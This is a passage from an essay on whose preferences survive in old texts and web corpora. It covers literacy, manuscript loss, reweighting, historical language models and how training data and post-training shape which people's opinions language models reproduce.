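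Finally, law can lag behind opinion. Legislatures amend and repeal laws, so a machine that follows current law will get these updates without anyone rewriting its values. Until a law changes, verdicts like those of the English juries may be better evidence of what people think than the statute. Kolt and colleagues also warn that AI systems may increasingly help to write laws and judgments. If so, new laws will be weaker evidence of what people want, because machines will have supplied some of the content.

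### Chronicles, patrons and hindsight

Histories describe choices that no law or lawsuit recorded, but their authors often depended on someone powerful. John Rous, an English priest, wrote a history of the earls of Warwick while Richard III was king. He praised Richard for punishing people who oppressed the commons. After Richard died in battle and Henry VII took the throne, Rous wrote that Richard had spent two years in his mother's womb and been born with teeth and shoulder-length hair.

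Like the court poet's praise, neither account is good evidence of what its author thought. But the first suggests that Rous expected his readers to admire a king who protected ordinary people from extortion.

Historians also know how events turned out, which the people they describe didn't know when they acted. A chronicler may call a commander bold if his attack succeeded and reckless if it failed, even though he made the same choice with the same information. To infer what he wanted, a machine needs evidence of what he believed when he attacked. A letter he wrote the night before would be better than a chronicle written 20 years later.

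Historians deal with these problems through source criticism, the practice of working out where a text came from before deciding what to believe. They ask who wrote it, when, for whom, how the writer could have known, and whether it is genuine. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla exposed a forged document in which the emperor Constantine supposedly gave the pope power over the western empire. He did this partly by showing that its Latin contained words from a later period.

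Another important check is whether sources are independent. Suppose five chronicles report that a town welcomed its conqueror, and each report is twice as likely if the town did welcome him as if it didn't. A machine that starts at 50 percent should become about 97 percent confident in the claim if the five chroniclers wrote independently, but only about 67 percent confident if four of them copied the fifth.

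A machine could copy much of this practice, and could do some of it better than any historian. It can compare the wording of thousands of chronicles to find which ones borrowed from others, and spot words too modern for a document's supposed date. Judging motives is harder. Historians give extra weight to a statement that damages its author, but a machine can't apply that rule without prior information about what the author wanted.

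What we can learn from a history also depends on what other people have preserved and described. A historian can examine the ink, the handwriting and the repairs to a page, while a machine that reads only a transcription can't. John Rous made two copies of his history of the earls of Warwick, one in English and one in Latin. When Richard III lost the throne, Rous removed the praise of him from the Latin copy. He no longer had the English copy, so its original text survived. If that copy had been destroyed, the clearest evidence that Rous had ever praised Richard would be gone.

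## Whose preferences survive in old texts?

John Rous could write and had powerful people to write for, but most people who lived under Richard III left no writing of their own.

A dairymaid in an English village in 1640 might have grazed her cow on the common and wanted it left open when the landowners wanted to fence it off. A machine can learn her preference from a text today only if somebody wrote it down, somebody else kept or copied the page, and a library later scanned it well enough for software to read. The preferences of people like her are lost at every stage.

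### From a villager's wish to a modern corpus

The historian David Cressy estimated that about 30 percent of men and 10 percent of women in England could sign their names in the early 1640s, based on how many people signed documents and how many only made a mark. Some of the others could read, since schools taught reading before writing, but reading leaves no record of what the reader wanted. Two centuries later, about two-thirds of grooms and half of brides signed the marriage register.

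If a woman couldn't write, someone else could still record what she wanted. A clerk might take down her words in a lawsuit over common land, or a landowner might complain in a letter that women had torn up his hedges. His complaint would be good evidence of what the women wanted.

Most handwriting never reached a printer, and modern collections consist largely of print. For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) assembled about 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913. Books from two library collections make up more than 99 percent of the text. Politicians' debates in Parliament supply 193 million tokens, about five times the 39 million from defendants, victims, witnesses and lawyers in trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court.

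Texts also had to survive after they were written down. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much medieval European fiction has been lost, using a method that ecologists developed to estimate the number of unseen species. As the University of Antwerp's *How much medieval literature did we lose?* explains, the study treats each literary work as a species and each surviving manuscript of it as a sighting. The more species a birdwatcher has seen only once, the more they have probably missed. The best-known formula, by the statistician Anne Chao, gives a minimum of about f₁² / 2f₂ unseen species, where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. If 40 tales each survive in one manuscript and 20 in two, at least 40 more have probably been lost.

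According to Scientific American's *How Much Medieval Literature Has Been Lost?*, the 3,648 manuscripts in the study are about 9 percent of the more than 40,000 that once existed. A larger share of the tales survives, because a tale needs only one surviving copy. Hyperallergic's *Over 90% of Medieval Manuscripts Have Been Lost, Study Says* reports that nearly a third of the tales have been lost. English literature fared worse than most. Smithsonian Magazine's *How much medieval literature has been lost over the centuries* gives survival rates of 7 percent for English manuscripts and 38 percent for English works.

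*Forgotten books* also finds that survival depends on how evenly people copied their literature. Suppose two countries each have 10 tales and 100 manuscripts, and each manuscript has a 9 percent chance of surviving. If the first country made 10 copies of every tale, about six will survive. If the second made 91 copies of one favourite and one copy of each other tale, it will probably keep the favourite and at most one or two more. The surviving record therefore exaggerates how widely people shared the taste for that favourite. Copying was expensive, so the number of copies is good evidence of what the buyers wanted, but the buyers were mostly religious houses, nobles and rich townspeople. The estimates also leave out every story that people told but nobody wrote down.

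A surviving book still has to get into a digital collection. Researchers often trace cultural change with word counts from Google Books, which covers about 6 percent of all the books published over several hundred years, according to *Diachronic semantic change in language*. In *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) explain why these counts are a poor guide to a culture. The collection is in effect a library with one copy of each book, so a bestseller counts no more than a book nobody bought, and one prolific author can add new phrases to the counts whether or not anyone reads them. The number of manuscript copies of a medieval text gives some evidence of its popularity, but Google Books counts leave out this kind of evidence. Academic writing has also taken up a growing share of the collection, so some apparent cultural changes only reflect changes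 in what libraries bought.

*The rise and fall of rationality in language* mentions further influences, including Google's rules for choosing books and passing fashions in genre. It found the same trends in the New York Times as in books, which makes it somewhat less likely that librarians' choices or genre fashions explain them. But journalists and authors came from much the same educated part of society, so their agreement doesn't show that everyone else followed the trends. *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies* concedes that print culture may not always represent culture as a whole.

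Finally, software has to turn a photograph of the page into text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) found in *Introducing talkie* that a language model learned only 30 percent as efficiently from standard machine transcriptions of old texts as from human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Standard software works best on clean pages with plain layouts, so it is likely to make more mistakes on a cheap ballad sheet than on a well-printed volume of sermons. Newer systems make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts, which is worse for anyone studying what people used to think.

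### Can reweighting repair the sample?

Suppose that 5 percent of the people in Joan's county wrote 95 percent of its surviving text, and that 80 percent of these writers favoured fencing the commons. Among everyone else, 30 percent favoured it. If each text reflects its writer's opinion, then:

Support in the text = 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 30 = 77.5 percent

Support among the people = 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 30 = 32.5 percent

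A machine that took the text at face value would report that a large majority supported a policy that two-thirds of the county opposed. More text from the same writers would increase its confidence in that estimate without making it more accurate.

The usual fix is reweighting, which counts under-represented groups more heavily so that a sample matches its population. Here the machine would divide the weight of the prolific writers' texts by 19 and multiply the weight of the other texts by 19. Each text from the larger group would then count 361 times as much as one from the smaller group, and the estimate would be the correct 32.5 percent.

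Reweighting works only if the remaining 5 percent of the text is a fair sample of the people it stands for. If most of it comes from prosperous tenants who hoped to rent the fenced land, and 60 percent of them favoured fencing, the reweighted estimate would be 61 percent, still wrongly showing a majority in favour. The sample is also small. If 1,000 texts survive, only 50 come from the larger group, and chance alone could easily move the reweighted estimate by 12 percentage points in either direction.

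A group that wrote nothing is harder to deal with, because the machine has no texts from it to count more heavily. Suppose tenants make up 45 percent of the county and wrote all of that remaining text, while labourers like Joan make up 50 percent and wrote nothing. Even if the machine measures the other two groups perfectly, support across the county could be anywhere from 17.5 percent, if every labourer opposed fencing, to 67.5 percent, if every labourer favoured it. To narrow this range, the machine has to assume something about labourers, such as that they agreed with tenants, or find another kind of evidence.

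Economic historians have a similar problem when they use software to fill gaps in old records. In *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) tested a program that guessed the sex of 3,271 Stockholm taxpayers in 1920 from their names. It was right 81 percent of the time, but its errors made the pay gap look too small. Women earned roughly 44 percent as much as men according to the true records, and 49 percent according to the program's guesses. Checking a random tenth of the taxpayers by hand corrected almost all of the error. But the correction is invalid if historians choose the sample for convenience, and they can't draw a random sample of the opinions of labourers who left no record of them.

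### Oral and ethnographic records

Some people who left no writing spoke to someone who could write. Between 1936 and 1938 the Federal Writers' Project, a US government programme, interviewed more than 2,000 people who had been born into slavery. Their accounts contain what the Jamaican merchant's book left out, including what it was like to fear the sale of one's children. However, most of those interviewed were children when slavery ended, and most of the interviewers were white, at a time when speaking frankly could put a black Southerner in danger.

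Anthropologists have recorded the customs and stories of many societies that had no writing. These anthropologists often depended on interpreters and on the people willing to talk to them, who might be the senior men. Storytellers also adapt old stories to suit current quarrels, so a tradition about an ancestor's wishes may reflect the teller's wishes more than the ancestor's.

Experts can also combine such accounts with archaeology. *Large Language Models' Expert-Level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* draws on Seshat, a databank with 36,000 data points on 600 past societies. The paper acknowledges that historical knowledge leans towards the West and recent periods, a bias the databank can only partly correct. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen recommends court testimony, parish registers and inventories of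 dead people's goods, which are closer to Joan's world. If an inventory shows that a poor widow owned one silver spoon, that is evidence she preferred keeping it to selling it.

### Asking a modern model to speak for the past

Some researchers hope that language models can recover past opinions that nobody surveyed. The easiest method is to tell a modern model to write as if it were, say, 1913. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program that estimates when a text was written dated most of the results to the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples of period prose instead of one didn't help.

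Further training on period passages worked better. The results fooled the dating program but were less convincing to experts. When experts had to pick the genuine passage from four answers to the same question, three of them written by models, they chose the real one 56 percent of the time and the specially trained model's answer 30 percent of the time. Another group of experts, who judged answers one at a time, found it hard to say how prejudiced a passage had to be to sound right for 1914. If people with doctorates in the period are unsure of this, they can't easily check whether a model expresses the period's values accurately.

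A modern model can do much better when it has real survey answers to work from. Kim and Lee (2023) trained one on the General Social Survey, which asked 68,846 Americans for their opinions between 1972 and 2021. The model estimated public opinion in years when the survey had left a question out, and in tests its estimates correlated at 0.98 with the real figures. But the method needs a fair sample of people who answered similar questions, and no such sample exists for 1640 or even 1900.

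In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and further trained Llama 3, a modern model, on it. They made a small and a large version for each of nine centuries, 18 models in all. They measured the models' values with 5,104 questions, many of them moral dilemmas, and grouped the answers under 19 headings.

The collection is 99.94 percent English, and the paper's figures imply that about two-thirds of it is legal text. Religion features most in the sixteenth century and drops sharply after the seventeenth. Qiu and colleagues connect the peak with the Reformation and the drop with the Enlightenment, but one of their main sources, a collection of early English printed books, stops at 1700, so part of the drop may come from the change of sources. The models also began as Llama 3, which had already been trained on text about the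 abolition of slavery and votes for women, so nobody can be sure how much of the sixteenth-century model's answer to a moral question comes from the sixteenth century.

### Models that have read only old text

To avoid this hindsight, several teams have built historical language models, which train wholly or mainly on text written before a chosen date. These are the best-known ones that started from scratch:

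| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |

It is difficult to keep modern text out of a model's training data, because old books acquire modern introductions and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Levine and colleagues, who made Talkie, found that it contained information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Post-training can add more modern influence, because developers usually train chatbots on modern conversations. Talkie learned to converse partly from etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, but its developers used a modern model to judge its answers, which they say inevitably influenced its behaviour. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM.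 Apart from a short list of words such as "the", each answer in its post-training could use only words from the old passage it came from. In tests on 2,344 historical events, TypewriterLM was worse at predicting descriptions of events after 1913, as it should be.

A clean cutoff removes hindsight, but the model still learns from whoever wrote the old texts. When Breen asked 70 copies of Talkie for their profession, age and home, they overwhelmingly described themselves as men, often in London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. He also asked 100 copies what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. Talkie therefore blends the opinions of several generations, and someone who asks it what people wanted in 1930 may get an answer that reflects the mid-1800s.

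Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*, hope that models like their own Ranke-4B will extend measures of attitudes and beliefs back in time. They also repeat a warning that such models inherit the inequalities of archives, including whose records survived and which languages dominate. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) shows how much less old text is available in Polish than in English. The two best-known machine-readable collections of old Polish held 13.5 million tokens and about a million words, far too little to train a useful model. The paper's own corpus has 3.1 billion words, which is far more than those collections but still a small fraction of what Talkie had in English. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar model for Classical Chinese, which only a small educated minority could write.

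### How well do these models represent past opinion?

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 866 questions built from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. The team looked for neglected perspectives, such as those in books by women and the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man. Many questions specify whose view the model should give. One asks how the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have described, in 1922, the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu credited Indians themselves, but one of the wrong answers comes from a British government report that credits Macaulay. General information about what people thought in the period would not be enough to choose between these two answers.

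The researchers scored models in two ways. In the first, they measured which answer each model gave the highest probability. Talkie did best, but when the task was to recognise a passage written from a particular viewpoint, it rated the real one as more probable than the wrong ones only about 25 percent of the time. In the second, the researchers scored answers the models wrote themselves, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. GPT-5.6 scored highest with 71.7, while GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 and Talkie 32.9.

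So the models trained on text about later history produce the best imitations, though these still tend toward caricature, with too many "thees" and "thous" and exaggeratedly pious women. For learning about preferences, the first kind of score matters more. One convincing imitation of a Victorian clergyman doesn't show how many clergymen would have agreed with him, but a model that had learned the real probabilities might. Underwood and colleagues conclude that no model yet scores well enough for such research. They add that published writing disproportionately reflects elite experience, so even a perfect score on a test based on it would not show that a model represented ordinary people in 1850.

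The most direct check would compare a model's opinions with those of a representative sample of people from its own time. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this, though the study had a different purpose. It asked 240 people in Britain and the United States to predict how a model would judge contested matters, such as a married woman taking a job when her husband could support her. Half of the participants predicted Talkie's judgments and half predicted GPT-5.5's. Before and after the task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the Talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group.

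Eight of the questions came from old Gallup polls, so the researchers could compare Talkie's usual answer with the majority's. The two matched on five questions. Coin tosses would do at least that well 36 percent of the time, so this is very weak evidence that Talkie reflects public opinion. It isn't strong evidence against it either, because the polls date from the 1930s to the 1960s and opinion may have changed. Early Gallup polls also aimed to represent voters, and so under-represented women, the poor and black Southerners.

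Yakura and colleagues describe the model as an extension of what people wrote and preserved, and they warn against treating its answers as what people in 1930 believed. The participants had no such warning, and many thought less of a whole generation after talking to the model, though nobody has shown that its answers match that generation's views.

### Should dead people's preferences count?

Even a machine that could infer exactly what Joan wanted would still need a rule for what to do about it. On one view, her preference still counts, because people care about some things that happen after they die. Someone who wants her grandchildren to live in peace wants them to actually do so, not just to die believing that they will. Courts enforce wills, and most people think it wrong to break a promise to a dying friend as soon as he dies.

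The ancient philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because when it comes we no longer exist. If he was right, nothing that happens now can make Joan's life better or worse. Another problem with counting the dead is that they outnumber the living by about 13 to 1. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. If a machine gave everyone equal weight, the dead would outvote the living whenever the dead all agreed.

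Moral change makes it harder to accept the preferences in old texts as they stand, because dead people can't reconsider and many of their wishes rested on beliefs we now know to be false. Villagers who wanted to drive out a supposed witch, for example, wanted to be safe, but she was no danger to them. A machine could try to estimate what they would have wanted if they had known this, but the more it corrects them, the more its answer depends on the assumptions of living people.

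Counting the preferences of the dead wouldn't necessarily favour old prejudices, though, because it would include the woman in the merchant's account book as well as the merchant. Some of what looks like moral change in the record may be people who had always objected finally being able to publish. But a machine would have detailed evidence of the merchant's wishes and would have to infer most of hers from little evidence.

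The other view is that old texts matter only as evidence about people alive now. Some wants seem to change very little. People today fear hunger and dislike being cheated, much as Babylonians did, and agreement across thousands of years is a good reason to expect a stranger to feel the same. But where values have changed, old texts can mislead. A model that gave every century equal weight would attribute to living people opinions that few of them hold, a danger Hibbard warned of.

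Old texts might also show where values are heading. One ProgressGym task is to predict later values from earlier ones, so that AI systems don't make today's moral mistakes permanent. But the task rewards matching the values of later centuries, as if later values were always better. They can be worse, as Germany's laws were in 1938 when they were far crueller than in 1928. There are also only nine centuries of text to learn from.

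Changes in who writes can also look like changes in what people want. Suppose nobody in Joan's county changes their mind about fencing the commons, but schools spread until the original 5 percent write only 40 percent of the text. In the text, support for fencing falls from 77.5 to 50 percent. A machine would infer a large shift in opinion and might predict that it will continue, even though the only change is that more people have learned to write.

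The second view is safer for a machine that has to act. Joan can't veto a machine's decision the way Harriet could veto her robot's hotel booking, so a machine acting on Joan's behalf couldn't discover that it had misread her. Under the second view, the wishes of the dead can still matter, because many living people care about what their ancestors wanted. If Joan's descendants want the common left open because she fought for it, the machine should count that as the descendants' preference.

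## Whose preferences does the internet represent?

About seven in eight adults alive today can read and write, and most people have some access to the internet, so the modern written record includes a far larger share of people than older records did. It is still a poor sample, because some groups go online more than others, a minority of internet users write most of the text, and developers choose only a small part of that text to train on.

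### What a training corpus contains

Most developers start with Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that regularly copies part of the web and gives the copies away. Few leading companies say what they do with it, so the best evidence comes from open models, whose makers publish their data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI, web pages from Common Crawl supplied 76.1 percent of the 5.93 trillion tokens in its main training mix. Academic PDFs supplied 13.6 percent and computer code 6.9 percent. Most of the rest was mathematics, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04 percent.

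How much of the web is in English depends on who is counting. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, compare Common Crawl's pages from July 2026 with a count of websites by the survey company W3Techs. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, gives figures for the whole web:

| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of websites (W3Techs) | Share of all web pages (OBDILCI) |
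|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40.6 percent | 49.6 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Turkish | 1.3 percent | 1.6 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Persian | 0.7 percent | 0.9 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Arabic | 0.7 percent | 0.6 percent | 3.7 percent |

Arabic has several times as many speakers as Turkish but only half as many pages in Common Crawl. If OBDILCI is right, much of the shortfall comes from the crawl rather than from Arabic speakers being reluctant to write. The crawl matters more than the web for a language model because the model can learn only from pages that have been collected.

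Developers often reduce the other languages further. Olmo 3's makers discarded every web page that their software did not identify as English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that multilingual text made up 5 percent of the data mix for Nemotron 3 Nano. Even corpora built to be multilingual are lopsided. One of them, mC4, has 2.7 trillion tokens of English and 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Tens of millions of people speak Javanese, but 600,000 tokens is only about as much text as five novels.

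It is harder to say which countries the text comes from. Common Crawl sorts pages by the ending of their web address, so a page with a ".de" address counts as European. In 2026, European endings account for 29.7 percent of pages, Asian ones for 8.9 percent and African ones for 0.6 percent, although Asia has more than half of the world's people and Africa almost a fifth. But 45 percent of pages have addresses ending in ".com" or ".net", which can be used anywhere, so a Nairobi shop with a ".com" address is not counted as African.

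Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, used web addresses to try to assign a country or territory to 30.9 billion documents from two open web collections. They could do so for only 26 percent, and they warn that an address doesn't show where the writer lives. The largest group was English from the United Kingdom, with 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa from Malawi had 546.

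The text from many of the smaller groups also comes from very few sources. Al Ghussin and colleagues analysed nearly 6,000 combinations of language and country by topic, and in about a third of them, more than half of the documents came from a single website. In 83 combinations, every document came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine translations. A machine that used such pages to infer the preferences of people in a small country might learn only what a foreign advertiser wanted them to read.

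### Why recent text and busy writers dominate

*Reflections and New Directions* notes that most documents in C4, a widely used English web corpus, date from after 2011. People publish more each year, while old pages disappear and most old books were never web pages. In February 2026, Common Crawl (2026) collected 2.1 billion pages, including 626 million at addresses it had never visited. If Olmo 3's makers had added all of TypewriterLM's corpus, which covers two centuries of English, it would have made up less than 1 percent of their training mix.

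Cleaning the data also favours recent text. When Olmo 3's developers found several nearly identical pages, they kept the one Common Crawl had collected last. That date shows when Common Crawl copied the page, not when somebody wrote the text, so a Victorian sermon on a website from 2023 counts as recent.

A recent record is mostly an advantage for a machine that serves people alive today. But a corpus mostly from the past fifteen years contains a lot about what people argued over in those years, and less about lasting wants that seldom make news.

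Some people also write far more than others. The Pew Research Center reported in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97 percent of American adults' tweets. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, cite research showing that relatively few people write most of Wikipedia. They also examined OpenWebText, a copy of the data used to train the early model GPT-2, and found that 1 percent of its web domains supplied 75 percent of its documents. The most common domains were large British and American news sites.

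OpenWebText is filtered further, because it contains only pages that users of the discussion site Reddit linked to and at least three people voted for. In 2016, 71 percent of Reddit's users were male and 59 percent were between 18 and 29. A page written by a retired nurse could be included only if it appealed to some Reddit users.

People who read and never post may want much the same things as people who post daily, but nobody can tell from the posts whether they do. Reweighting could in principle correct the imbalance, but it requires knowing who wrote each page, and most web pages don't reveal even the writer's country.

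### How corpus builders choose

Olmo 3's makers began with 252.6 billion web documents and used 3.15 billion of them, or about one in 80. Much of what they removed was spam, pornography or exact copies, which few readers would miss. But removing copies also removes evidence of preferences, because the number of times people repost a text is evidence of its popularity, as the number of manuscripts is for a medieval tale. *Olmo 3* notes that heavily duplicated pages tend to be better. Its makers dropped the copies anyway, planning to repeat pages that scored well on their own measure of quality.

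Developers usually measure quality with a classifier, a program that compares each page with examples of good writing. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier to find out whose writing such programs rate highly. The classifier learned to tell Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText from ordinary web pages, and gave each text a probability of being "high quality". They ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, then compared each school's average score with census data on its area.

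Schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each factor had a small effect by itself. Scores were 1 percentage point higher where house prices were double, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. Together, the factors imply a gap of about 11 points, other things being equal, between a school in a wholly urban county where 60 percent of adults have degrees and one in a wholly rural county where 20 percent do and houses cost a quarter as much. Most of the variation between schools had other causes, and the schools were not a random sample, since all of them used the same website template.

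The subject of an article affected its score much more than the school's wealth did. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower than similar ones that didn't. This is a drawback when training a machine to learn preferences, because people generally use "I" when they say what they want. The classifier also rated unreliable news outlets as highly as reliable ones, so its scores largely reflected style.

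Current filters select for different kinds of text. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) records that OLMo 2, which preceded Olmo 3, used the top 10 percent of web pages as ranked by a classifier called DCLM. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) explain that this classifier gives high scores to text resembling a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Olmo 3's developers trained their classifier on chatbot conversations and on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Another popular filter, FineWeb-Edu, scores pages for educational value.

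Filters used to favour pages that resembled a newspaper or an encyclopedia, and now they favour pages that resemble a helpful answer. Filters that reward clear explanation probably still favour educated writers, but only a repeat of the school newspaper test could show by how much. They may also exclude useful evidence of preferences. A post that reads "I hated that job and I'd take it again tomorrow for my kids" has little educational value, but it reveals more about what its author wants than a good article on photosynthesis would.

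Developers also adjust the balance of subjects to improve scores on standard tests. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures of web text to predict which mixture would do best. For MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the best mixture had much more science, history and health. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, it had more about homes, hobbies, fashion and beauty. Developers don't make these adjustments to represent what people care about, so the amount of text about a subject such as gardening may depend on which test they want the model to do well on.

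### What happens when models answer opinion polls

A more direct way to find out whose views a model reproduces is to give it questions from opinion polls. Researchers usually compare the probability it assigns to each answer with the percentage of people who chose that answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether leading models answered consistently enough for this and found that they often didn't. Minor changes to a question's presentation changed the results. A model's agreement with a culture on one set of issues did not predict its agreement on others, and instructions to answer as a member of a particular culture had erratic effects.

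These findings make it hard to interpret the best-known studies, which date from 2023. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The gap between the models and the public as a whole was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Old people and widowed people were among those the models represented worst.

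Durmus and another group of colleagues (2023) extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They asked a model made by Anthropic 2,556 questions from two international surveys. By default, its answers most resembled those of people in the United States and in some European and South American countries. When they asked it to answer as people in another country would, its answers moved closer to those people's answers, though sometimes by reflecting stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably produce the views of that language's speakers.

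*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT's answers with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. A correlation this strong across so many countries is unlikely to be random noise. But a different question format might change the result for any one country, so the study is better evidence of a general tilt towards the United States than of how well GPT matched any particular country.

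None of this shows that the web caused the tilt, because post-training could also have caused it. Companies pay people to rate a model's replies by rules the companies write. The best way to separate the two causes is to put the same questions to a base model and to its tuned version. In the American study, the base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while the answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closer to those of liberal, educated and well-paid people. Much of the political tilt therefore seems to have come from post-training.

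Tuning also made the models' answers less varied. One tuned model assigned a probability above 99 percent to approving of President Joe Biden, when Americans were sharply divided about him. Its answers didn't reflect the distribution of public opinion, even if the base model had learned it.

The corpus surely matters too. In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) expects a model trained only on English, or only on the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, to complete the sentence "Mao Zedong was..." more critically than one trained only on the simplified characters used in mainland China. A model trained for neutrality would give facts about Mao instead, and a pollster could not tell from that answer alone which texts the model was trained on.

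Post-training can also change how a model describes a group more than how it treats that group. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, cites research on models that described African Americans in flattering terms but still showed prejudice against text written in African American dialect. He argues that pretraining can't distinguish acceptable regularities from harmful ones. Most nurses work in health care, and most would wear a dress to a formal occasion. A corpus contains statistical evidence of both. The same problem affects evidence of preferences. Text that mentions many female nurses may reflect what women wanted to do, or which jobs employers would give them.

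Text in a language may not favour the people who speak it. The review *Bias in Large Language Models* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which models working in Arabic sometimes favoured names and other things associated with the West over Arab ones. This may be partly because Arabic pages, like pages in most languages, discuss Western films, products and politics.

### When machines write the record

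All the inferences so far assume that a person chose the words, which has been much less safe to assume since late 2022. In *Delving into*, Spennemann (2025) used the frequency of words that ChatGPT overuses to estimate that at least 30 percent of the text on active web pages came from AI, and probably closer to 40 percent. The estimate is rough, because people pick up these words from chatbots and newer models use them less.

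Estimates for particular kinds of new document are somewhat firmer. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by late 2024, AI had helped to write about 18 percent of the text in American consumers' complaints about financial companies and about 24 percent in corporate press releases. These estimates come from a statistical model fitted to large collections of text from before and after ChatGPT's release. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, and these shares have probably risen.

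When a man asks a chatbot to write a complaint to his bank about a fee, the letter still shows that he wants his money back and that he chose to send it. It is weaker evidence of how much he minded the fee. Any anger in it may reflect how such letters are usually written rather than how he felt, and if a letter takes ten seconds to write, he might send one about a fee he barely noticed.

Pages that nobody asked for are worse evidence. If a website's owner uses a language model to generate 10,000 articles on how to choose a mattress, the articles show that he wants advertising revenue, but almost nothing about how people like to sleep. They are not 10,000 independent opinions, because they all reflect what the model learned from earlier text and the habits it acquired in post-training.

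Developers also add machine-written text on purpose. About half of the main training mix in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model* comes from three collections that combine filtered web pages with synthetic text. Synthetic text can be useful for teaching a model mathematics or clear prose, but it supplies no new evidence about what people want. Filters may increase its share further, because a classifier that selects pages resembling GPT-4's conversations will probably score pages written by GPT-4 highly.

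### Finding out what other people want

One remedy is to collect text in more languages. Common Crawl invites speakers of languages other than English to suggest websites to crawl. Vaughan (2025), an engineer there, reported that 67 people had made 266 contributions, adding more than 4,700 addresses. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the effort is still tiny beside a monthly crawl of about two billion pages.

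More text in a language does not guarantee text from more kinds of people. Persian is no longer short of raw text, and one corpus has 72.9 billion tokens. But Mortazavi and colleagues point out that news, blogs and web pages can dominate such collections, while private conversation and regional usage remain scarce. They also say Persian lacks preference data, which record people's choices between possible replies. Without such data, developers may have to tune a Persian-speaking assistant on the judgements of people who speak other languages.

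A language doesn't represent a single population either. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the mix of cultural topics in English pages from India and the United States. The difference was more than 30 times as large as nearly all the differences between random splits of one country's pages. The exact figure means little because their topic labels were unreliable, but a corpus could still contain plenty of English and very little about what concerns people in India.

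Adding digitised libraries would extend the record further back in time. *Common Corpus* (2025), a large open collection, has sections for cultural works and government documents that include writing by people who died before the web existed. These people were mostly authors and officials, so the collection covers more centuries but leans further towards the educated.

Surveys deal with the problem directly, because the researcher chooses the people instead of waiting for them to write. A random sample of 1,000 adults measures support for a policy to within about 3 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Text from volunteers has no such guarantee, even if it runs to a trillion words. Real surveys fall short of this ideal because many people refuse to take part. They also cover only the questions somebody thought to ask, and people can tell a pollster they would pay higher taxes for better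 schools without having to pay them.

Surveys could complement text by showing where it misleads. If a machine estimates from web text that 70 percent of a country wants a new railway and a good survey finds 40 percent, the machine's designers know to distrust the web on that subject. They would have to be careful about applying the correction to other subjects, because Khan and colleagues found that a model can match a culture on some issues and not on others. Accuracy on railways is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on marriage.

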